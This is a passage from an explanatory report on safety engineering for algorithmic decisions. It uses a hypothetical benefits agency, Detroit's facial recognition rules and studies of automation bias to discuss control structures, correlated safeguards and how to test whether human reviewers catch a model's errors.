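She also cites studies in which different groups assessed the same system and calculated very different frequencies. Analysts had put the probability of an accident at one in a billion or less for several systems that later had one, including Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger. These accidents show what can happen when people rely on low estimates, though not how often such estimates are right. Leveson describes a review of five airliner accidents and one near accident. In several of these cases,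 people had decided that specific protection was unnecessary because of such calculations.

Aviation guidelines partly share her caution. They deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead demand more rigorous development where errors would be more serious. But Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require numerical targets for machine learning components, and offers a way to derive them. A trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are not random either. The inputs, however, arrive with different frequencies. Pai therefore defines the probability of error as the combined frequency of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

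P(error) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong.

Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign on the ground. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment had assigned a share of that limit to missed signs, and Pai uses that share to calculate the model's permitted error rate per image. The invented agency could do the same. If it tolerates at most 4,900 wrong flags a year, the model's false positive rate must not exceed 4,900 ÷ 980,000, or 0.5%.

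Pai's definition answers part of Leveson's objection. An agency can estimate a false positive rate from a sample of past claims, but nobody can estimate the likelihood of an unknown design flaw that way. The estimate holds only while inputs keep arriving in the same proportions, and the opioid models show how easily those proportions change. It also does not cover *q*, which depends on people. Some hazards have no usable history, such as a faulty update that suspends every claim in a district overnight.

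Leveson accepts that no organisation can monitor everything and that it must set priorities, although she proposes to set them without probabilities. A forecast can help with that choice if the organisation uses it only to plan. Suppose that a clerk at the invented agency needs half an hour to read a flagged file and has 1,500 hours a year for the work. The agency would then need about 15 clerks to read the forecast 45,400 flagged files. If the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%, it would need between 12 and 22 clerks, and should be ready to hire more than 15.

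The agency should not remove a hazard from its list because the forecast is low. If it overestimates the number of wrong suspensions, it pays for some idle clerks, but if it dismisses a faulty update as too unlikely and the update happens, thousands of families could lose their income with nobody prepared to restore it. A hazard that could cause serious loss should keep its safeguard even when nobody can estimate its likelihood. The same applies to rare behaviour in language models, which needs other forecasting methods because even a large test may contain no examples.

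After launch, counts should replace the forecast. The agency expects about 3,800 flags a month. If claims arrive evenly and independently, chance alone will seldom move that total by more than about 120, so if a month brought 5,000 flags, the agency would know something had changed before reviewing any files. Learning how many flags were wrong takes longer, because reviews and appeals uncover only some of the mistakes. Outside checks can take longer still. Epic developed its opioid score in 2019, and Filter describes the evaluation published in 2026 as the first by outsiders.

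## Choose safeguards and combine them

The invented benefits agency expects its model to flag 29,400 correct claims a year. Before it hires clerks to check the flags, it should work out who or what can turn a flag into a stopped payment, because a safeguard only helps if it acts on that path. Analysts using STPA do this by drawing a *control structure*, a map of who or what directs whom, with commands going down the page and feedback going up.

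### Drawing the control structure

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start with a few broad boxes and add detail later. The box for whoever has authority goes above the boxes for the people or machines they direct. A first version for the agency might have four levels.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Budgets and fraud targets | Yearly totals of fraud found |
| Agency managers | Rules for suspending claims, the model's threshold | Monthly counts of flags and fraud found |
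| Clerks | Suspend or release a payment | The claim file and the model's score |
| Payment system | Pay or withhold | Confirmation from the bank |

The map records what the designers intend. In practice, people may not obey every command and feedback may not always arrive, but the map alone can expose gaps. At this agency, nobody who can suspend a claim learns how many suspensions were mistaken. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's beliefs about what it controls its *process model*. A clerk who hears only about the fraud that colleagues uncover may have a process model in which most flags are right, when the agency forecasts that only about 35% are.

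Analysts can find missing feedback by working out what information each controller needs to carry out its responsibilities. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes during a skid, so the designers supply it with the wheel speeds to detect skids. The agency's clerks must lift a mistaken suspension before the next payment is due, so they need to know the due date and whether the claimant has sent new evidence. The agency should therefore send claimants' letters to the clerk on the case as well as to the appeals office.

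### From commands to requirements

Analysts then check each command for unsafe control actions, including commands given at the wrong time or in the wrong amount. Jatho and colleagues did this for the opioid risk score in what they call the patient-care loop. The table lists the hazardous states they found. The requirements in the last column are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

| Risk score | Hazardous states that could follow | Possible requirement |
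|---|---|---|
| Not given | Doctors over-prescribe to a patient susceptible to addiction | A doctor must be able to tell a missing score from a low one |
| Given | A doctor or pharmacist abandons the patient; the patient misses the most effective treatment or gives up on medicine | Knowing a score must not lead anyone to abandon a patient |
| Too low | Doctors over-prescribe; too many false negatives | A doctor must be able to learn of serious risks that the score misses |
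| Too high | Doctors under-prescribe; too many false positives; all the states in the "given" row | A patient must not lose treatment because a score overstates the risk |

The "not given" row exists because a missing score defaults to zero, which a doctor could mistake for good news. The requirement leaves the solution open, so the software could show a blank, display a warning or make the doctor look up the patient's records. Jatho and colleagues call such requirements "solution neutral" and note that the best response may be redesign, monitoring or training, depending on the case. If analysts wrote "display a warning" into the requirement, nobody would consider the alternatives.

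Retraining the model cannot remove the hazards in the "given" row, because even an accurate score can lead to them. A state could instead hide the score when a patient is collecting buprenorphine, the addiction treatment that six pharmacies refused to give Ryan Ward.

A score that leaves out last week's prescriptions could mislead a doctor, so Jatho and colleagues seem to have been too quick to judge that timing did not apply to the score. The score is also arguably information rather than a command, since the doctor keeps the authority to prescribe. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two seldom changes the results, because a later step of STPA involves looking for missing or delayed feedback and should uncover the same problems.

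They recommend writing each unsafe control action as a sentence with five parts: who gives the command, how it goes wrong, what the command is, the context, and the resulting hazardous state. For the agency, one sentence is "a clerk suspends payment when the claimant has already proved their earnings, so the agency suspends a correct claim". The context matters because suspending a payment is sometimes right. Most of the opioid entries lack a context, so whoever turns them into requirements has to supply one.

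Analysts should list an unsafe control action even when a safeguard already covers it. Otherwise they would be assuming that the safeguard works, and nobody would notice the danger of removing it.

### Which safeguards to prefer

An organisation can redesign the system so that hazardous states cannot arise, keep the system from entering one, detect and end one, or limit the resulting loss. It should consider these options in that order, because the later ones depend on someone noticing a problem and acting in time. Kroll and colleagues argue that designing a system without points of hazard is better than controlling the risk at each one, and that AI developers give such design too little attention.

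The agency could redesign the process so that it keeps paying people while it investigates them. Suppose the average claim pays £200 a week and an investigation takes three weeks. Suspending every flagged claim would withhold 29,400 × £600, or £17.6 million a year, from families entitled to it. Continuing to pay would spend at most 16,000 × £600, or £9.6 million, on improper claims, and the agency could recover some of that later. This would shift the cost from the families to the public, which a minister might not accept.

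A narrower redesign would bar one use of the model. If the agency stopped scoring claimants with irregular earnings, it would avoid the 11,760 wrong flags forecast for them. It would also lose about 1,600 correct flags, a tenth of the total, assuming the model catches improper claims equally well in both groups.

**Prevention.** If the agency does suspend claims, it can require a second source of evidence, such as an employer's payroll record, before a clerk acts on a flag. It can also write to claimants two weeks before stopping their money, so they have time to send a payslip the agency has never seen.

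A daily cap on suspensions limits the harm from failures that nobody can forecast. The agency expects about 180 flags per working day, so a cap of 250 would seldom interfere with ordinary work. If a faulty update flagged every claim in a district overnight, the cap would limit the harm to 250 families until a manager investigated. Staged release also limits exposure. Starting in a district with 5% of the claims would produce about 1,470 wrong flags in a year instead of 29,400, although the model may behave differently in the next district, as the opioid model from Florida did in Pennsylvania.

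**Detection and exit.** The payment system could release the money automatically if no clerk has confirmed the suspension by the day before the next payment. A mistaken suspension would then end even if everyone had forgotten about it.

The agency could limit the loss from a suspension by offering emergency payments, keeping free school meals running, and providing appeals and compensation. These measures help a family whose money has stopped for any reason, including a clerk's hunch, so the agency should keep them even after a good redesign.

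### Detroit's rules on facial recognition

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a facial recognition search wrongly suggested him as a match. Before the arrest, they had shown six photographs to a shop employee, who picked out Williams. According to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit, the employee had not been present at the theft and had seen the thief only on surveillance video.

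The city adopted its first rules in 2019. An analyst had to verify each match, a supervisor had to approve it, and officers could not arrest anyone based only on a match. Police still misidentified Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. Williams's lawsuit ended with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which has a settlement and new police rules attached. The city did not admit liability, but it agreed not to weaken the new protections for four years, during which the court can enforce the agreement.

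The table matches Detroit's main rules to the hazardous states that Jatho and colleagues identified for police face searches. The pairing is an interpretation, since Detroit did not base its rules on an STPA.

| Detroit's rule | Hazardous state it addresses |
|---|---|
| Police may search only for suspects in certain violent crimes and home invasions, and never on video, on mobile devices or to check immigration status | Unauthorised or unintended use |
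| Examiners must reject unsuitable photographs and disclose any changes to an image | False match; unverified alteration of a photograph |
| Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off each lead | False match; operator error |
| Officers must complete training before requesting a search | Training deficiency |
| Each lead must carry a warning that the result is always false if the suspect is not in the database, and the dates of the matched person's photographs | Misplaced confidence in a result; perpetrator not in the database; out-of-date photographs |
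| Police need independent evidence before a photo lineup, and the officer presenting it must not know who the suspect is | Investigator bias |
| Police need further reliable evidence, beyond a match and a lineup, before seeking a warrant or making an arrest, and two commanding officers must approve | Wrongful warrant |

The ban on minor cases comes closest to a redesign, and it would have protected Williams, because it bars police from running a face search for a shop theft. The other rules prevent entries into hazardous states, mostly by adding checks. The department must also log every search and report weekly to a civilian board, which helps to detect violations. The rules for running a search do not set a maximum error rate for the software, so they do more to limit the consequences of false matches than to prevent them.

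Police now use the technology far less. BridgeDetroit reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. It puts the fall since 2023 at 91%, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the decline to the new policy. Some of it may have begun earlier, since the new forms carry a revision date of December 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts nine searches up to 28 December, which produced one lead and no policy violations. All nine were searches for Black men. The *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists one search between January and 29 March, in a murder case, which produced a lead and no violation.

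These are the department's own counts, and they cover searches rather than arrests. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often a search had led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023. A spokesperson confirmed in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary. The state police run searches for other forces, and when BridgeDetroit asked them how many Detroit had requested, they estimated that the records would cost $1,000.

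There is good evidence that exposure fell, but only weak evidence about whether the checks work. With two leads in about fifteen months, there could easily have been no wrongful arrests even if the checks were poor.

Outsiders may also disagree about which arrests to count. LaDonna Crutchfield sued over her January 2024 arrest, which took place before the settlement. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*, she says officers told her she looked like a woman in a surveillance video, while the city says facial recognition played no part. If the department defined the hazardous state as "police seek a warrant for an innocent person", it would count such a case whichever account is right.

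### Checks that make the same mistakes

The software and the shop employee who chose Williams had both worked from the surveillance footage, so the employee's choice did not independently confirm the software's match. If Williams resembled the thief in that footage, both were likely to make the same mistake. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation that helped to represent Williams, argues that combining the two creates "a rigged lineup", because a computer has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit.

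Engineers call a shared weakness of this kind a *common cause* of failure. Its effect on the invented agency is easy to calculate. If a clerk catches the share *a* of the wrong flags, and a second check catches the share *b* of those the clerk missed, then

mistakes left = wrong flags × (1 − a) × (1 − b).

Suppose that the clerk catches 70%, which the agency would have to test.

| Checks | Wrong flags left |
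|---|---|
| None | 29,400 |
| Clerk alone | 8,820 |
| Clerk, then an independent check that catches half of the rest | 4,410 |
| Clerk, then a supervisor with the same file and score who catches 20% of the rest | 7,056 |

Testing the supervisor on a random sample of wrong flags could hide the difference between the last two rows, because many of those flags would be easy cases that the clerk catches too. The supervisor might catch 50% of the sample, and so seem as good as the independent check, by catching 63% of the cases that the clerk catches and only 20% of those that the clerk misses. The agency must therefore measure *b* on the mistakes that remain after the first check.

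Supervisor review is also expensive. If the clerk wrongly dismisses 10% of the 16,000 correct flags, the supervisor receives the other 14,400 plus the 8,820 remaining incorrect ones. At half an hour each, reading those 23,220 files would take about eight full-time staff. They would prevent 1,764 mistakes, whereas an independent check with the same workload would prevent 4,410. The money would be better spent on new information, such as payroll records, than on another reading of the same file.

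Detroit's rules contain both types of check. The two examiners and the supervisor look at the same pictures, so they may well share errors, though no published figures show how often. The lineup rules do more to keep the evidence independent. A witness must have seen the suspect in person, and the lineup cannot include a photograph that came from a face search. But an honest witness may still pick an innocent person who resembles the culprit, so the final rule requires evidence beyond a match and a lineup. DNA or phone location records would be especially useful, because they don't depend on what a person looks like.

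An organisation might also use a second AI model to check the first, though both may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share errors, but the larger and more accurate models did so even when different companies had built them. These results may not hold for newer models or for benefit claims. The agency could check by running both models on past claims and counting the wrong flags that neither catches.

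Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations that multiply several small probabilities of failure and then ignore the tiny result. They also object to the "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures safeguards as slices of cheese and an accident as a moment when the holes line up, because they say it assumes that failures are random. At the agency, a file that makes an honest claimant look dishonest causes every safeguard to fail in the same way.

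### Whether added controls make a system safer

A second check can make the first one worse. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers oversee the same process, it can become unclear who is responsible, and each may make assumptions about what the other will do. If the clerk relies on the supervisor and catches only 50% of the wrong flags instead of 70%, 14,700 mistakes remain. The supervisor would have to catch 40% of those just to get back to the 8,820 that a careful clerk working alone would have missed.

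The sociologist Charles Perrow generalised this worry in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that one event triggers the next before anyone can intervene. Jatho and colleagues summarise him as saying that such systems fail even with redundant parts and fail-safes, and fairly often because of them. Each addition creates more interactions for the designers to foresee.

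Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. Known as the high-reliability school, they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to overlapping checks, constant training and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation.

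*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson and three colleagues, argues that Perrow was too pessimistic, that the Berkeley researchers were too optimistic, and that the debate between them confused reliability with safety. In Leveson's view, a control makes a system safer if it enforces the right constraint in the conditions that actually arise.

An accident in Moscow in 2012 supports her point. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in flight, so designers use software to lock them until sensors detect weight on the wheels. Leveson and Thomas describe how a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the sensors did not register the landing. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and raised the engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers were still locked, the engines drove the aircraft forwards, and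 it hit a highway embankment. Perrow could fairly cite the same accident, since a safety device helped to cause it, but this does not show that the aircraft would have been safer without the lock, which prevents pilots from reversing the thrust in mid-air.

Case studies are unlikely to settle the dispute. Perrow studied accidents and the Berkeley researchers studied organisations that had avoided them, so neither could show how the same organisation would have done with one more or one fewer check. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations may carry out risk management for its own sake, without checking whether it reduces any risk. Such a check costs money and may reassure people into being less careful.

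The invented agency can reduce the danger by treating every new safeguard as another controller and asking how its commands could go wrong. The automatic release could pay out on a claim that a clerk was about to confirm as fraudulent. The daily cap could delay an urgent suspension if less important ones have already used up the allowance. The warning letter could go to an old address, and a clerk might then take the lack of a reply as a sign of guilt.

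## Test whether human review works

The hypothetical benefits agency assumes that a clerk catches 70% of the model's wrong flags. If the true figure is 40%, twice as many families as it expects will lose their money by mistake. Governments often require human review without asking for such a figure. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a "human in the loop" as the default answer in US policy on government AI.

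Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green adds that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. He wants agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. Because reviewers are part of the system, an agency can measure how often they make mistakes, as it can for the model.

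### What people do with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

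| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI, so these figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

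Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. Their other three cases had no planted errors, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than the averages suggest. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

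Experiments on hiring have found similar deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview, across 1,526 trials. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favored one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor. However, the researchers had matched the résumés for quality, so participants had little reason to prefer another candidate.

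Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in their hiring and lending decisions. Improving the model therefore helped applicants more than relying on professionals to notice its bias.

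American judges, by contrast, often reject a risk score's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds little sign of over-reliance. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases but evaluated only one judge, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Decisions made with the score followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without it.

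Overriding an algorithm is useful only if the reviewer does so in the right cases. In one US city, judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of these judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

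### Where people and algorithms did better together

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in this group, although the agency investigated no more families overall.

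The workers considered more than the score when choosing which families to investigate. They knew what the caller had just alleged, which was not an input to the algorithm, and they discussed each case as a group. Their notes suggest that with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The gains were greatest in complex cases.

The trial compared social workers who had the algorithm's score with social workers who did not, so it directly shows that the score helped the workers. To find out whether the workers improved on the score, Grimon and Mills had to simulate decisions by the algorithm alone. They estimate that the workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but this evidence is weaker than the randomised result.

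For comparison, the Danish study *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at a recruitment agency whose recruiters can consult a list of AI recommendations before searching for candidates themselves. The table gives a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means equal chances.

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Contact the AI's top candidates without review | 0.699 |
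| Review the AI's list and contact some of the candidates | 0.791 |
| Search without consulting the list | 0.813 |
| Review the list, then search for more candidates | 0.854 |

Human review made the AI's list more balanced, but recruiters who only searched did slightly better than those reviewing the list. The best result came when recruiters could consider people outside the list as well as approve or reject the names on it. Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, partly based on how hard a job seemed, so differences between jobs may explain some of the improvement. The ratio also doesn't measure whether recruiters contacted the most suitable people.

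In all of these successes, reviewers had evidence that the algorithm lacked, and they could act on it. Making the advice optional is not enough. It was also optional for the doctors in Pakistan, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them consulted it. The successes are not typical of medicine either. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

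### Why reviewers miss mistakes

People defer more to advice that is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports this pattern and also reports that explanations from the AI do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. The note "unusual earnings pattern" beside a score gives a clerk at the invented agency a reason to believe the flag without a way to test it.

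Automation can also erode skill and attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people make poor backups for a machine because, when they are not in control, they lose practice and stop following the situation closely. Medical Economics reports that researchers found that endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lost skill after working with AI. A clerk who only confirms flags may likewise forget how to assess a claim from scratch.

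A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for correcting either. The judges who outperformed the algorithm considered facts it did not use, such as drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. But more information can also distract reviewers. After hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had committed a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The agency should therefore give reviewers evidence that bears on the claim, such as payroll records, rather than everything it holds.

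A reviewer can do only so much with this evidence in the time available. The Ford School (2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that requiring people to approve every decision leads to rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to review.

Some reviewers lack the authority to disagree, even if the rules give them the final say. In the study of the Dutch welfare tool Avola, a participant from a civil society organisation raised this concern about caseworkers. De Troya and colleagues write that a caseworker who departs from the tool's recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. This gives busy caseworkers a reason to follow the recommendation if doing so requires no explanation.

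Blame can have the same effect. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's bodywork absorbs a collision. Kroll and colleagues apply it to a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. The automated system had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern when a chatbot recommends a harmful drug and a hospital blames the nurse for not catching it. The driver or nurse may share responsibility, but if the hospital or car company only punishes that person, the next one will face the same impossible task.

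The prospect of blame also changes decisions before anything goes wrong. Albright studied US bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright finds this consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when an algorithm has recommended the same decision. The clerk at the invented agency faces a similar incentive. If she dismisses a flag and the claim proves fraudulent, she is on record as having overruled the model. If she confirms a wrong flag, she can point to the score, and perhaps only the family will notice. The agency should count both kinds of mistake, and investigate the file, the workload and the instructions before it blames the clerk.

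### How many clerks the agency needs

The agency expects 45,400 flags in a year and needs about 15 clerks to spend half an hour on each. If it hires only eight, each working 1,500 hours, they have 12,000 hours in total, or 16 minutes for each flag. The catch rates in the table are assumptions.

| Clerks | Minutes per flag | Share of wrong flags caught | Wrong flags that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
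| 15 | 30 | 70% | 8,820 |
| 8 | 16 | 40% | 17,640 |

Halving the staff would double wrongful suspensions, but the agency could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed every one. Each of the seven missing clerks would have prevented 1,260 wrongful suspensions a year.

If the agency can afford only eight clerks, it could give them half an hour for each file and continue paying any claim they do not reach. They would read 24,000 randomly chosen flags and pass about 4,660 wrong ones. That is fewer than with 15 clerks, but about 7,500 improper claims would go unread. The agency could also shorten the queue by raising the model's threshold. With either choice, it could see the consequences of its staffing decision, which 16-minute reviews would hide.

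### A test with known errors

The agency can measure the catch rates, rather than assume them, by adding *seeded errors* (cases whose correct answer it already knows) to the queue. The mammogram study and the trial in Pakistan both used this method. A test for the agency could have five steps.

1. Collect past claims that investigators have fully checked, including a random sample. Families who appeal may differ from those who do not, so appeals alone would give a misleading selection.
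2. Change the names and dates, and add the files to the ordinary queue with their original scores. Include right flags as well as wrong ones, or a clerk could pass by dismissing everything. Tell clerks that tests take place, but not which files are tests, and make sure that no decision on a test file can stop a real payment.
3. On some files, hide the score until the clerk has recorded a judgement. Then show it and record the final decision.
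4. Log the time spent on each file, the documents the clerk opened and whether the clerk overruled the flag.
5. Randomly vary the conditions, for example by giving some clerks 16 minutes per file and others 30, or by adding payroll records to half of the files.

The fifth step shows whether the catch rate falls from 70% to 40% when time is short. The agency should repeat the test after changing the model, and occasionally give clerks files without a score to see whether their own skill is declining.

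The test need not be expensive. If *c* is the catch rate and *n* the number of wrong flags in the test, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n).

If clerks catch 70% of wrong flags, testing them with 320 wrong flags would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points for the catch rate. Adding about 170 right flags would preserve the normal mix. Reading all 490 files would take 245 hours, about 1% of the yearly review time. Each of the 15 clerks would see only about 21 wrong flags, so the margin of error for an individual would be about 20 points. The test can therefore reveal problems with the process, but it should not be used to rank clerks.

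If clerks record a judgement before they see the score, the agency can separate their own mistakes from those the score causes. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, compared participants' answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the feedback would help overall if it were right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, which raises the threshold to about 42%. These thresholds come from X-rays and may not hold for benefit claims, but the agency could calculate its own. Only about 35% of its flags are right, which is below the students' threshold, so showing scores to new clerks might do more harm than good.

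Even if the agency hides the model's score, clerks know that the files in their queue were flagged. The agency should therefore mix in some claims that the model cleared. It should also look for files in which every clerk misses the mistake. These files may lack the evidence that would reveal it, in which case more time or training will not help.

Sometimes an accident provides a similar test. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a software fault had shown staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Like the social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills, they had information besides the score. An organisation that finds such a fault should save the original records before correcting them, because they show how reviewers behaved outside a test.

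### Reading the overrule rate

Many organisations already know what share of recommendations their reviewers reject. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses this rejection rate to judge whether oversight of a welfare system exists only in name. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it, but it may also mean that the model is usually right. If 99% of recommendations were right, a perfect reviewer would reject only 1% of them.

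The rate at which clerks overrule flags is more informative when the agency knows how many flags are wrong. At the invented agency about 65% are, so a clerk who overrules 5% must be missing most of the mistakes. Even a plausible rate can mislead. Both clerks in the table below overrule 49% of flags, but the careful one overrules 70% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, while the other chooses at random.

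| | Overrule rate | Wrong flags caught | Right flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 49% | 20,580 | 1,600 |
| Random clerk | 49% | 14,400 | 7,800 |

The two clerks overrule flags at the same rate, but the one who does so at random lets through about 6,200 more wrong flags and dismisses about 6,200 more right ones. An organisation can tell the clerks apart only by testing them on files with known answers.

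*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The agency could check for this by comparing how often clerks overrule seeded wrong flags with high scores and with low scores. If the evidence in the files is equally clear but clerks catch far fewer of the high-scoring errors, the score is probably influencing them.

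Time per case also needs careful interpretation, because an experienced clerk may dismiss an obvious mistake in two minutes, while a confused one may spend an hour on a file and still get it wrong. But if a clerk confirms a suspension in 40 seconds without opening the payroll record, the agency has good reason to review that decision before the family's next payment is due.

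## Record each entry into a hazardous state

The invented benefits agency can use seeded files to measure how often its clerks miss a mistake in a test. To find out how many real families lose their money, and for how long, it also needs to log every entry into the hazardous state "the agency suspends a correct claim" and count the claims that could have led to such an entry.

### What the log should contain

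The agency can confirm an entry only after a review or an appeal, so it should open a record for every suspension and add the verdict when it arrives. A record might look like this.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit | Stopped 3 March, released 19 March | Gives the time in state, 16 days |
| Verdict and its source | Claim correct, according to an appeal | Confirms the entry |
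| Model version, threshold and score | Version 4.2, 0.70, 0.83 | Shows whether an update changed the entry rate |
| Group | Irregular earnings | Shows who bears the mistakes |
| Safeguard that acted | Appeal; the automatic release did not run | Shows which safeguards work |
| Outcome | One payment missed, rent late | Records the loss |
| Cause number | 117 | Links entries that share one fault |

The agency must also count its exposure by group and model version. Suppose the old version of the model led to 60 wrongful suspensions in 30,000 scored claims, and the new version led to 40 in 10,000. The new version's entry rate is twice as high, even though it led to fewer wrongful suspensions.

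A missing field is hard to fill in later. YouTube's reviewers used to log what they did to a video but not why, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* gives this as one reason some removals still have no stated cause.

The agency also needs a rule for counting repeated suspensions. If it suspends a claim on Monday, releases it on Tuesday and suspends it again on Thursday over the same payslip, the agency could count one entry or two. A sensible rule is that the second suspension continues the first unless the family has received a payment in between. Otherwise, a manager could shorten the average time in state by releasing claims for a day. The log should keep all the dates so that anyone can recount under a different rule.

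When one fault affects many people, the agency needs to count both the entries into the hazardous state and the faults that caused them. If a faulty update wrongly suspends 250 claims, the agency should record 250 entries to measure the harm, but only one fault to repair. Similarly, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during a single blackout.

A change in how events are counted can look like a change in how often they happen. Since the April–June 2025 reporting period, YouTube has counted each channel it shuts down only once, even if the channel broke several rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Anyone comparing totals from before and after that change needs to know about it. An organisation that keeps its raw records can recalculate the older figures under the new rule.

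### Who notices an entry

The agency can learn about wrongful suspensions from five sources, each with a different blind spot.

| Source | Example at the agency | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | The payment system lists suspensions that outlast a payment date | Anything for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Random audit | Investigators recheck 500 suspensions each quarter | Most rare events, and facts missing from the file |
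| Staff reports | A clerk almost stops a payment because a payslip was in the wrong file | Mistakes that staff do not notice or fear to admit |
| Complaints | A family appeals | People who give up or don't know they can appeal |
| Outside counts | Welfare advisers tally clients whose money has stopped | People who never seek advice |

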